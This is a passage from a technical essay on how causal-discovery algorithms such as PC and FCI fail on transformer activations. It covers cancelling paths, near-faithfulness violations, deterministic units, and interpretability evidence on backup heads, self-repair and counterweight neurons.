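More data would not reveal the error, because the wrong graph can produce exactly the same joint distribution. It does so if X₁ and X₃ are independent with variances 1 and 1.64, and X₂ equals 0.5X₁ + 0.49X₃ plus noise of variance 0.61. Conservative PC returns the same wrong graph because X₁ and X₃ are dependent given X₂ in its extra test, as they would be if X₂ were a collider. An analyst who knows that the network computes X₂ before X₃ can reject the arrow from X₃ to X₂, but that alone does not restore the missing edge between X₁ and X₃.

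Cancellation can sometimes be detected. Faltenbacher and colleagues give an example in which a direct edge X → Y cancels a longer indirect path, X → Z → W → Y. PC deletes X–Y and returns the undirected chain X–Z–W–Y. X and Y should be dependent in this chain, but PC found them independent. Faltenbacher and colleagues propose checking for such contradictions by comparing each test result with what the finished graph implies, which requires no new tests.

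The first example contains a triangle, meaning three units that all have edges to one another, and the second does not. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov condition and a weak minimality assumption, every undetectable violation of faithfulness involves a triangle. They take this as a reason to trust causal discovery more when the graph is sparse. The result is less reassuring for transformers, where any three units in different layers can form a triangle. The number of triangles depends on how many of the possible edges carry an effect.

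A cancellation can also create a false edge elsewhere. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a four-variable graph. It also happens in the example if we add a unit X₄ that receives the same inputs as X₃ with the same coefficients and has no edge to X₃. PC then deletes X₁–X₄ as well as X₁–X₃. Separating X₃ from X₄ requires conditioning on both X₁ and X₂, but X₁ is no longer a neighbour of X₃ or X₄, so PC never tries that set. Given X₂ alone, X₃ and X₄ still have a partial correlation of 0.11, and PC keeps an edge between them. Conservative PC does the same because it uses the same skeleton search.

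Jahn and colleagues' algorithm, m-conservative PC, avoids this error. It first estimates an undirected graph that links two units if they are dependent given all the others. It then draws its conditioning sets from the units within m steps of the pair in that graph, regardless of which edges it has already deleted. In the four-unit example, X₁ and X₂ are both one step from X₃, so the algorithm tests whether X₃ and X₄ are independent given both and removes the false edge. In the linear Gaussian setting, the expected share of false discoveries is at most (Δ + 1)α + p, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any unit has, α is the significance level and p is the probability that the estimated undirected graph lacks a link it should have. The proof assumes only a very weak form of faithfulness. But the guarantee covers false edges and false arrowheads, not missing edges, and the algorithm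 would still delete X₁–X₃ and X₁–X₄.

### Effects that no pair of units reveals

Adjacency-faithfulness can fail without any cancellation between paths. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) studies noisy versions of exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose an analyst picks prompts so that half are in French and half in English, and within each language half are code and half are prose. A unit Y is active on 80% of the prompts that are either French or code but not both, and on 20% of the rest. Y is then active on 50% of the prompts in each language and 50% of those in each format. If unit X records the language and unit Z records the format, every pair of the three units is independent, and PC deletes all three edges at level 0.

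X and Y become strongly dependent once Z is known. Among the code prompts, Y is active on 20% of those in French and 80% of those in English. The violation is therefore detectable from the data, since no directed acyclic graph on three units is faithful to this pattern. Fisher's test would still not detect it, because if all three ordinary correlations are zero, so are the partial correlations. Only a test for nonlinear dependence can detect the effect.

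The failure depends on how balanced the prompts are. If French and code appeared independently, each in 1% of prompts, and Y computed XOR without noise, Y would be active on 99% of the French prompts and 1% of the others. Sparse features are therefore fairly safe from this problem. It is more likely in a carefully balanced prompt set, which a good experimenter would normally build.

Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, *2-adjacency faithfulness*. It allows an edge X–Y if X and Y are dependent given every set of other units, as before. It also allows the edge if the dependence appears only when the test includes a third unit W, which must be a parent or child of X or share a child with it. Any two of the three must then be dependent given the third, whatever else the test conditions on, and X must not have an edge-like dependence on W alone. This last requirement excludes the cancelling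 triangle, whose dependences match those of an ordinary collider.

With only three units, the dependences show that one is a collider but not which one. In a transformer, the collider would have to be the last unit computed. Marx and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm to find each variable's parents, children and children's other parents under their assumption, but left a full causal discovery algorithm to future work.

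### Exact violations are rare, near violations are not

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the three-unit example, c must equal −ab exactly. In a cube with coordinates a, b and c, the points that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has zero volume. The other polynomials in the table also define surfaces, and a larger graph has more of them, but any finite number of surfaces has zero total volume. If the coefficients follow any smooth probability distribution, the probability of an exact violation is therefore zero.

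Zhang and Spirtes accept the mathematics but point out cases it does not cover. The dog bite would make no difference to the explosion however likely the dog was to bite, so the example does not depend on finely tuned coefficients. Self-regulating systems are another case. Whether a furnace is on now has no effect on the temperature much later, because the thermostat corrects for it. The assumption of a smooth random draw also needs an argument in a trained network, because an optimiser chose the weights.

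Uhler and colleagues make an objection that applies even if the weights are random. With a finite sample, PC cannot distinguish a zero correlation from a very small one, so it fails near the surfaces as well as on them. The region near the surfaces has positive volume, so random weights have a nonzero chance of falling in it. In the example, with 10,000 samples and α = 0.01, PC will more often than not delete X₁–X₃ if c is between about −0.43 and −0.37.

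To measure that volume they use *strong-faithfulness*, which Zhang and Spirtes introduced earlier. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, for every pair of units and every conditioning set S, the partial correlation is at most λ in size if and only if S d-separates the pair. Every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero must therefore exceed λ in size. λ plays the same role as the bound c in Kalisch and Bühlmann's proof that PC eventually finds the right graph.

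PC does not need all of this, so Uhler and colleagues also define a restricted version. It covers linked pairs, with conditioning sets no larger than the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the graph, and the two ends of each triple. They argue that PC essentially needs the restricted version, and that conservative PC needs only the part about linked pairs.

They then generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted how many violated strong-faithfulness. The table below gives approximate results for graphs of ten units with an average of two neighbours each. The last column gives the sample size at which λ equals the cut-off of Fisher's test at the 1% level.

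| λ | Share of graphs that violate strong-faithfulness | Matching sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 670 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 67,000 |
| 0.001 | 70% | 6.7 million |

Increasing the data from 67,000 samples to 6.7 million lowers the share only from 90% to 70%. The share rises with the number of units and the density of the graph. Counting only linked pairs and the smaller conditioning sets reduces the share slightly, mostly in sparse graphs.

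These percentages count a graph as a violation if even one of its partial correlations falls below λ, so they aren't error rates for edges. PC might get every other edge right, and some of the correlations belong to tests it might never run. The percentages show that PC's guarantee of a completely correct graph seldom applies, even to small sparse graphs with plenty of data. *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) tested PC more directly in simulations, where it recovered even the skeleton poorly as the number of nodes grew. The paper attributes this to faithfulness becoming less likely to hold.

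Some of the near violations are only weak edges, which an analyst might not mind losing. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. Near violations became much less common in trees, where only one path joins any two units and nothing can cancel. They also became less common in sparse graphs generally, but stayed about as common in dense ones, where strong effects can cancel as easily as weak ones.

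The share of violations depends on the graph's shape as well as its size. For a tree with p units, Uhler and colleagues prove that the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), because each of the p − 1 coefficients has probability λ of being smaller than λ in absolute value, and one such coefficient is enough to cause a violation. With λ = 0.01, the bound is 9% for a tree of ten units and 37% for ten units in a single loop.

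In the worst shape they analyse, one unit feeds all the middle units, which all feed one last unit. The exponent is then (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1). For ten units that is 1,032, and the bound exceeds 99.99%. Simulations for this shape came out close to the bound, and raising the minimum size of the coefficients made hardly any difference. A network contains this shape when an early unit feeds eight parallel attention heads that all feed the same later neuron.

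All of these results assume that the algorithm must infer the causal order, and Uhler and colleagues remark that the problem would not arise if the order were known. They also assume coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. Every surface passes through the point where all coefficients are zero, so a distribution with more small coefficients gives more near violations. If most direct effects between a transformer's units are weak, which seems likely when each unit can receive input from hundreds of others, near violations would be more common in a transformer than in the simulations.

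## Deterministic units and shared inputs

Most of the examples so far gave each unit its own independent noise. The units of a transformer have none, since each is a fixed function of earlier ones and only the prompts vary. (Dropout, which switches units off at random, normally operates only during training. Sampling affects which word comes next, but not the activations for a given text.)

PC depends on noise because its tests compare the variation left in two units after accounting for some others. In a neural network, where units are computed deterministically from their inputs, there may be no variation left.

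### What remains of a unit given its inputs

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying its nonlinear function. Conditioning on all of those inputs leaves the sum with no variance. A partial correlation divides the covariance of two residuals by the product of their standard deviations, so any partial correlation between this sum and another variable becomes zero divided by zero.

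The values of some units in a layer can determine the values of others in the same layer. Suppose an MLP has 3,072 neurons and reads a residual stream with 768 dimensions. All 3,072 weighted sums depend on the same 768 numbers, so any 768 of the sums normally determine the other 2,304.

PC rarely conditions on that many units at once, so some variation usually remains. This variation comes from inputs that the test didn't condition on, and other units may receive those inputs too. Suppose an early neuron Y and a later neuron W have no effect on each other. Each is the unweighted sum of eight independent inputs with variance 1, and they share four of these inputs.

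| Inputs the test conditions on | Partial correlation of Y and W |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| two of the shared inputs | 0.33 |
| three of the shared inputs | 0.20 |
| all four shared inputs | 0 |
| all eight inputs to Y | undefined |

PC gets the right answer only in the fourth row, where the analyst has recorded every shared input and the unshared ones serve as noise. One unrecorded shared input leaves a correlation of 0.20, far above the cut-off of 0.026 for 10,000 samples, so PC keeps a false edge. A hundred weak unrecorded inputs, each with weight 0.1 in both neurons, would have the same effect as a single strong one.

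An unrecorded input that two units share is a *hidden common cause*. It makes their noise terms dependent, which breaks the Markov condition among the recorded units. Recording more units removes hidden common causes but also removes the noise. The compromise in the fourth row requires inputs that feed into only one unit, and these are probably scarce in a transformer, where all the neurons in a layer receive the same stream.

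Knowing the order of computation does not solve this. It allows a single test per pair, which conditions on everything else that precedes the later unit. In a fully recorded network, that includes all the inputs to the earlier unit, so the earlier unit has no variance left either.

### A chain that PC takes apart

The damage is easiest to see in a chain X → Y → Z, where Y is a function of X alone and Z depends on Y plus some noise. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, work through what PC does with it. At level 0 all three units are dependent, so PC keeps every edge. At level 1 it finds two independences:

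- X and Z are independent given Y, as the graph implies. PC deletes X–Z.
- Y and Z are independent given X, because X fixes Y and a constant carries no information. PC deletes Y–Z, although the edge is real.

PC keeps only the X–Y edge and leaves Z isolated, whichever of the two tests it runs first. This contradicts the level 0 results, in which Z was dependent on both X and Y. An analyst would notice the problem by comparing the finished graph with the stored tests, but not by looking at the graphs alone. If fine-tuning doubled the effect of Y on Z, the Y–Z edge would be missing from both checkpoints' graphs.

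Y and Z are independent given X whatever function maps X to Y, so every choice of weights violates faithfulness. The usual defence of faithfulness, that violations require an unlikely coincidence, therefore does not apply here. The violation is of adjacency-faithfulness, the part of the assumption PC most needs. Marx and colleagues list deterministic relations among the causes of adjacency-faithfulness violations, and Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that such relations also violate all the weaker versions of faithfulness.

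Li and colleagues also show the failure in real data. They took five variables for 3,000 people from the US census: age, sex, occupation, annual income, and an adjusted income equal to annual income times a constant. PC with Fisher's test linked the two incomes to each other and deleted every edge from either of them to age, sex or occupation, which would mean that income is unrelated to all three.

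Whether PC makes this mistake depends on the conditional independence test it uses. Fisher's test subtracts only the best linear prediction, so any nonlinear part of a function stays in the residual as if it were noise. Suppose X is a standard normal variable, Y = max(0, X), and Z is Y plus independent noise of variance 1. X determines Y completely, but a linear prediction from X leaves 27% of Y's variance unexplained. The partial correlation of Y and Z given X is then 0.29, and PC correctly keeps the edge between Y and Z. With a more flexible test that could fit max(0, X), no variation in Y would remain after conditioning on X, and PC would wrongly remove the edge.

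This is luck, and the same limitation can also create false edges. For example, a second neuron, W = max(0, −X), responds when X is negative. Since W = Y − X, predicting each neuron linearly from X leaves the same remainder. Their partial correlation given X is therefore 1, and PC keeps an edge between them even though neither affects the other. GELU and SiLU, the smoother functions that many language models use, satisfy the same identity.

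### Why no graph fits

One might hope that PC merely searches badly and that some other graph would match all the independences. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, prove that there is generally no such graph. Their proof uses the *intersection axiom*, which concerns three variables X, Y and Z:

If Z is independent of X given Y, and Z is independent of Y given X, then Z is independent of X and Y together.

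D-separation always obeys this rule. Suppose an open path leads from Z to X or Y when nothing is conditioned on, and that it reaches Y first. The part of the path from Z to Y does not contain X, so conditioning on X cannot block it, and X does not d-separate Z from Y. The same argument applies with X and Y swapped. So if both conditional separations hold, no such path exists.

Statistical independence satisfies the intersection axiom when every combination of values has a positive probability, but not in general. Garrabrant and colleagues give a counterexample in which X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is the mean plus noise. Z is independent of X given Y, because Z depends on the list only through its mean. Z is also independent of Y given X, because the list determines the mean. If a graph were both Markov and faithful, its d-separations would match these independences exactly,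 so Z would be d-separated from X given Y and from Y given X. By the intersection axiom, which d-separation always satisfies, Z would then be d-separated from X and Y together. The Markov condition would make Z independent of them, but Z depends on the mean.

The argument holds whichever way the arrows point, even if Z has no noise of its own. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on interpretability, applies it to networks and concludes that no faithful directed acyclic graph exists over activations, since every neuron is a function of the layer below. That conclusion is right when all activations are recorded but too strong when only some are. In the example with eight inputs, a graph over Y, W and the four shared inputs is both Markov and faithful, because Y and W each have four unrecorded inputs of their own.

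An older repair, *D-separation* with a capital D, keeps the graph and changes the rule for reading it. *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm*, by Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues, defines the rule so that a non-collider also blocks a path if the conditioning set fixes its value. For example, if X fixes Y and Y feeds two later units, conditioning on X now separates those units. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the rule still misses the independence of Y and Z given X, where the fixed unit, Y, is at the end of the path. Mabrouk and colleagues add that the rule does not make the graph easier to learn from data.

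### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues instead replace the graph with a *factored space model*, which describes the possible outcomes as combinations of independent *factors*. With two coin flips, for example, each flip is a factor, and together they give four possible outcomes. Every variable is a function of the factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories do not overlap.

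Conditioning requires more care because it can make factors depend on each other. If two coins are known to have landed the same way, the first coin's result depends on both coins. The history of a variable given an event is therefore the smallest set of factors that determines the variable once the event is known, and that the event does not make dependent on any factor outside the set.

The chain X → Y → Z needs two factors. Factor 1 sets X, and factor 2 is the noise in Z.

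| Known | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| the value of X | none | none | 2 |
| the value of Y | 1, or none if Y fixes X | none | 2 |

Y and Z share no factor once X is known, and neither do X and Z once Y is known. With nothing known, Z shares factor 1 with both. The model therefore reproduces the set of independences that no graph could. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent.

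The theory still has large gaps when applied to real networks. It covers only variables with finitely many values, whereas activations are effectively continuous. It also gives no procedure for finding the factors behind a set of prompts. An analyst who builds prompts by crossing languages with formats knows two of the factors, but nobody knows the independent factors of ordinary web text. Treating the whole prompt as one factor is always allowed, but it is useless because every unit that varies then has the same history. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them but do not develop it.

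Histories are also poorly suited to finding what fine-tuning changed, because they list the sources that a unit depends on but not the units that pass the dependence along. In the table, X and Y have the same history, so the histories do not show whether Z reads from Y or directly from X. If fine-tuning doubled the effect of Y on Z, no history would change. Factored space models explain why a causal graph fails to capture the independences, but they do not yet provide a way to locate an altered edge.

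### Recording fewer units, or detecting determinism

The easiest response to these problems is to analyse a small number of coarse units. With 20 attention heads out of 144, each summarised by one number, the recorded heads will seldom determine one another's values, and PC will run without trouble. But leaving out the other units introduces hidden common causes and hidden intermediate steps. If A affects B only through an unrecorded unit M, PC can at best draw an edge A–B. A change in how M responds to A would then look like a change in that edge, even though B still computes the same function of its inputs.

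Another option is to keep all the units and use a method designed for deterministic relations. Mabrouk and colleagues review several. One older proposal removes every variable whose value the others determine. In a complete recording of a forward pass, this would remove almost every variable after the prompt.

Mabrouk and colleagues modify PC instead. Before accepting that X and Y are independent given a set S, their algorithm estimates the conditional entropy of each unit given S, which is zero if S determines the unit. If either entropy is near zero, the algorithm disregards the test. In the chain, this keeps the edge Y–Z, and PC finds the correct skeleton as long as Y does not also determine X. The method requires discrete data, so activations would have to be binned. With many bins and a large S, most combinations of values occur only once, and every unit then appears deterministic.

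By design, the modified algorithm also removes the edge X–Y when S determines X and every member of S is a neighbour of Y, because X then adds nothing to S for predicting Y. This is reasonable if the aim is to represent a probability distribution compactly, but it is a mistake when locating causal effects, because the deleted edge may be real. For example, a late neuron can take input from both a middle neuron and all of the middle neuron's inputs.

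Disregarding tests can cause the opposite error, keeping false edges. Mabrouk and colleagues show this with an earlier algorithm by Wei Luo. In their example, X affects Y and Z, which together determine T. Only the set {Y, Z} separates X from T, but because that set determines T, the algorithm disregards the test and keeps a false edge X–T. In a network, a unit's inputs always determine it, and they are often the only units that separate it from earlier ones. An algorithm that disregarded all such tests would keep a great many false edges.

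Li and colleagues take a different approach with an algorithm called DGES, which looks for deterministic relations by regressing each variable on the others and checking whether any variance remains. It then searches for the graph with the best score, which in large samples is the one with the fewest edges that satisfies the Markov condition. The search is exhaustive among the deterministic variables and their neighbours, so it becomes slow when there are many. The method assumes no hidden common causes, and its guarantee covers only edges that have a non-deterministic variable on at least one end. Inside a group of variables that determine one another, it may return a fully connected graph even if the true graph is a simple chain. That is harmless when the group is height, weight and body mass index, but in a complete recording of a network, nearly all the units would belong to such a group,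 and the guarantee would cover almost none of the edges.

Only one of these methods allows both hidden common causes and deterministic relations. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every variable is a linear mixture of independent sources, which standard signal-processing techniques can separate if the sources are not Gaussian. Sparse features might suit this non-Gaussian requirement better than they suit Fisher's test. But transformers violate the linearity assumption, and the method also requires each variable to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. A transformer receives no new randomness after the tokens enter, so two deep units that both draw on the whole prompt would break this condition.

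*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) describes a discovery method called ENCO and maintains that only interventions can identify a deterministic variable. Setting Y by hand breaks its tie to X, so any effect on Z must then come from Y. The paper reports that ENCO works well on deterministic graphs when it has interventional data. Interventions are easy to perform in a neural network, which weakens the case for relying on observational data.

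### Allowing for hidden common causes

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) is the standard variant of PC for data with hidden common causes. Like PC, it starts from a complete graph and deletes edges when it finds independences. Averin and colleagues describe an additional stage in which FCI tries conditioning sets from beyond the immediate neighbours of a pair of variables, because with hidden causes the neighbours may not be enough to separate the pair.

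The main difference is in the output, which is a *partial ancestral graph*. Each end of an edge has one of three marks:

- An arrowhead at Y means that Y does not cause X.
- A tail at X means that X causes Y, possibly through other variables.
- A circle means that the data do not settle the matter.

FCI can sometimes establish that two variables have a hidden common cause, which it indicates with an edge that has arrowheads at both ends. Suppose Y and W are dependent because of an unrecorded input, a recorded unit A affects only Y, and another recorded unit B affects only W. A is independent of W, so Y must be a collider on the path A–Y–W. Likewise, B is independent of Y, so W must be a collider on B–W–Y. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at each end of the edge between Y and W.

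That inference required two units with very selective effects. Without such units, most edge marks remain circles. FCI begins with a circle at both ends of every edge (*Online Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, 2019), so if it finds no independences, it returns the complete graph and no causal conclusions. The order of computation would supply an arrowhead at the later unit of each pair. The circle at the earlier unit would still leave three possibilities: the earlier unit affects the later one, they share a hidden cause, or both. An analyst needs to distinguish these cases to tell whether fine-tuning changed a direct effect.

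FCI's running time can grow exponentially even when the true graph is sparse, according to *Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017). A faster variant, RFCI, skips the additional stage and gives a slightly less informative graph. *Iterative Causal Discovery in the Possible Presence of Latent Confounders* (2021) cites reports that FCI removes many true edges.

More fundamentally, FCI addresses only half of the problem. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) notes that FCI still assumes faithfulness. In the chain where X fixes Y, FCI would find the same two independences as PC and delete the same two edges.

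### One node for a whole head or layer

The units so far have been single numbers, but an attention head outputs a vector, often with 64 or 128 coordinates. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, study how to treat such a vector as one node. Their main example comes from climate science, where the question is whether sea temperatures across the Pacific affect air pressure across the Atlantic. They compare three approaches:

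- The component-wise approach runs causal discovery on every coordinate and then looks for edges between the two groups.
- The aggregation approach first reduces each vector to one or a few numbers, such as its average or its first principal component (the direction in which it varies most).
- The vectorised approach tests whether whole vectors are independent of each other.

Ninad and colleagues favour the third in principle. Coordinates of one vector may determine one another or affect one another in cycles, and either would cause errors in a component-wise search. Neither matters if the vector is a single node, because faithfulness then only has to hold between vectors. For a transformer, this would remove the problem of redundancy within a head. It would also remove the worry that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, since a test on the whole vector need not depend on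 the choice of axes.

Conditional independence is hard to test even for single numbers, and harder for long vectors. Comparing two 64-dimensional heads one pair of coordinates at a time takes 4,096 tests for each conditioning set. Aggregating each vector into fewer variables avoids this but can lose real effects. If one head affects another only through its second principal component, an analyst who keeps only the first will find no edge. Fine-tuning could easily act on such a direction, since the direction it changes need not be the one with the most variance. Ninad and colleagues propose scores that measure how well the aggregated variables preserve the independences among the vectors, and a procedure that adjusts the aggregation until the score is acceptable.

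Determinism between nodes remains when the nodes are larger, and it can get worse. Suppose each node is the whole residual stream after one layer, at every token position. Each node then determines the next, so three successive layers form a noiseless chain X → Y → Z. With a perfect conditional independence test, PC leaves the third layer with no edges. If each layer also preserves enough information to recover the one before it, any one of the three determines the other two, and PC-stable deletes all three edges, even though each layer completely controls the next.

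## Opposing and redundant paths in trained networks

Determinism breaks faithfulness whatever a network's weights are, but cancellation depends on the weights. Interpretability researchers keep finding parts of language models that work against each other, even though the usual defence of faithfulness treats cancellation as a coincidence too unlikely to worry about. Most of these researchers were studying why models often still give the right answer after an experimenter disables the components that normally produce it.

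### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The experiments use *ablation*, which removes a component by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt. The experimenter then checks the *logits*, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model. When a prompt says that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit in which three *name-mover* heads help write the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers reduces this margin by only 0.28 because eight *backup* heads compensate, an effect known as *self-repair*.

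McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing with whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects occurred even though the models were trained without dropout, which switches units off at random and so would be an obvious cause of redundancy.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and for each token identified the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most. That neuron typically opposed the head's effect before the ablation and did so less afterwards.

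Self-repair has two possible explanations. A spare component may start working when the primary one fails, or a component may have opposed the primary one all along and stop when there is nothing left to oppose. The second explanation would mean that the intact model contains paths of opposite sign, which cancellation requires. A single ablation cannot distinguish the two explanations because it shows the component's response at only one point.

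### Weakening a signal by degrees

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore weakened a signal in steps. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found a *core* of one or two MLP neurons that carried 53 to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

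Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The experimenters set the neuron to

a(d) = (a + a′)/2 + d(a − a′)/2,

where d is the *dose*. At d = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at d = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at d = −1 it has the partner's value. Ordinary ablations are also points on this axis, but the dose varies from prompt to prompt. Replacing the neuron with its average gives a dose near zero on average, but it reached 5.1 in size on some pairs.

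At each dose they measured the contribution of later *directions*, which were mostly single neurons or channels of attention heads. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, keeping the core at the same dose in both runs, and recorded how far the margin fell. For a direction r, the result roughly followed a straight line:

E(d) = own + γd.

The intercept, own, is what r contributes using information from elsewhere. The slope, γ, measures how strongly r is coupled to the core. If γ is negative, r contributes less to the right verdict as the core's signal grows, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a *counterweight*. If γ is positive, r passes the signal on and is a *relay*. The contribution of a spare that switched on after a failure would instead stay flat as the dose fell to some level, then rise.

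Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

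The evidence is stronger for a smooth, standing response than for a linear one. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. But a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. Directions whose input weights aligned with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, though alignment did not predict the slope's sign.

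Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 Small, with two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the core could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest, with a slope of −0.89, was a head already known for suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict. The next strongest had a slope of −0.13. Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third responded along a curve. It received most of the signal through the strongest counterweight, and the curve straightened once they controlled that counterweight too.

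Five of the seven counterweights were documented backup heads, which support the right answer, but less so while the name movers are working. A counterweight opposes the core's influence but does not necessarily oppose the right answer.

The base checkpoints of all four larger models responded in the same way, so pretraining produced these couplings. Fine-tuning changed their relative strength. In the base version of Mistral, the counterweights restored 24–25% of the margin that the intervention removed, compared with 8–11% in the fine-tuned version. The drop was about as large in Qwen, from 22–27% to 9–10%, and smaller in Gemma, from 11–13% to 6–9%. Fine-tuning had made the verdict much stronger without strengthening the counterweights in proportion.

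### From opposition to near-independence

A core neuron, a counterweight and the output form the same triangle as in the earlier example of two cancelling paths. The core lowers the margin through the counterweight and raises it by other routes. If all responses are linear, γ is the part of the core's effect that passes through the counterweight, and the published figures give a rough estimate of how much cancels. For each model, the table uses the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues feature. The net effect is the average fall in the margin when the core takes its partner's value.

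| Model | Net effect of the core | Part through the counterweight | Share of the positive effect cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.1 | −0.03 | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.6 | −0.73 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2 | −1.16 | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.3 | −0.40 | 11% |

Most counterweights are weaker than the three larger ones here, since the neurons' median slope was only 0.03 in magnitude, but several together could cancel more. They do not cancel everything, because the core still carries more than half of the verdict. But this study could hardly have found complete cancellation, since it selected core neurons for their large net effects.

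The name movers are a more extreme case. When Gong and colleagues ablated them, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and the margin fell by 0.28. If the backups account for all of the compensation, the ablation removed about 1.39 from the margin and the backups restored 80% of that.

Partial cancellation leaves two units dependent, so it does not violate faithfulness, but it may violate strong-faithfulness, which requires the dependence to exceed a threshold. If a second path cancels a share f of a weak effect, detecting the remainder takes roughly 1/(1 − f)² times as many samples, which is 1.6 times as many at 22% and 25 times at 80%. A correlation of 0.5 reduced by 80% would be about 0.1, which PC would still detect easily with 10,000 independent samples. The correlation would have to shrink by about 95% to fall below the cut-off of 0.026.

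PC may be more likely to delete the counterweight's own edge to the output. The core raises both the counterweight and the output, so the two tend to rise together even though the counterweight lowers the output. In the three-unit linear model, their correlation is exactly zero when the fraction of the core's effect that the counterweight cancels equals the fraction of the counterweight's variance that the core explains. If both were 22%, the counterweight would look independent of the output, and PC would delete a real edge. Ahmad and colleagues do not report how much of the counterweight's variance the core explains.

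Cancellation looks far heavier when one adds up every component. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual neurons and attention channels. Across 18 models, the negative contributions totaled a median of seven times the net, enough to cancel seven-eighths of the positive ones. In the model Oskin studied most closely, cancellation was even heavier among the inputs to individual components.

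This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it sounds. Oskin's sums describe one prediction at a time, whereas an independence test depends on variation across prompts. A component that always lowers the logit by the same amount correlates with nothing. The opposition is also spread across many components. Ignoring signs, about half of that model's 46,080 components were needed to account for 90% of the contributions. Oskin looked for circuits dedicated to suppressing a rival token and found none.

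*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to exact cancellation. In five of seven model families, a layer's addition to the residual stream points partly against the previous layer's. The cosine between the two additions averages about −0.2, so if they are equally long, the second undoes about a fifth of the first. When the experimenters scaled up the first layer's addition, the opposition grew almost linearly, which suggests that the second layer responds directly to that addition.

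Patrawala and colleagues then estimated how the second layer responds to a small push along each direction in the stream. Among the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, many responses clustered near −1, meaning that the second layer cancelled the push. Others clustered near +0.5, meaning that it added half as much again in the same direction. If one unit writes along a direction with a response of −1 and another unit, two layers later, reads along it, the direct connection between them and the path through the middle layer would cancel, and PC would delete the edge.

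This would be an exact violation only if the reversal were complete on every prompt. The measured responses only cluster near −1, and each is for a small change on one token. The middle layer might also copy the information to another direction before erasing it from the first. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that one layer produces several readings of a token and the next removes those that do not fit the context. If so, the erasure would differ between prompts, and the two units would usually remain dependent.

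### Backups that matter only after a failure

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that have almost no coupling in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Gong and colleagues built a method to find such components. They ablate a head and measure how much the model's output changes, then remove the primary circuit and ablate the same head again. The head's score is how much larger the second effect is than the first, so a head with the same effect both times scores zero.

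In GPT-2 Small, this score ranks a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The figure is 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model, and 76% for ranking heads by their importance after the removal alone. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave only 40%, so the score depends on which circuit is missing. The heads it selects also repair the damage. When the experimenters removed the name movers but held the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.90.

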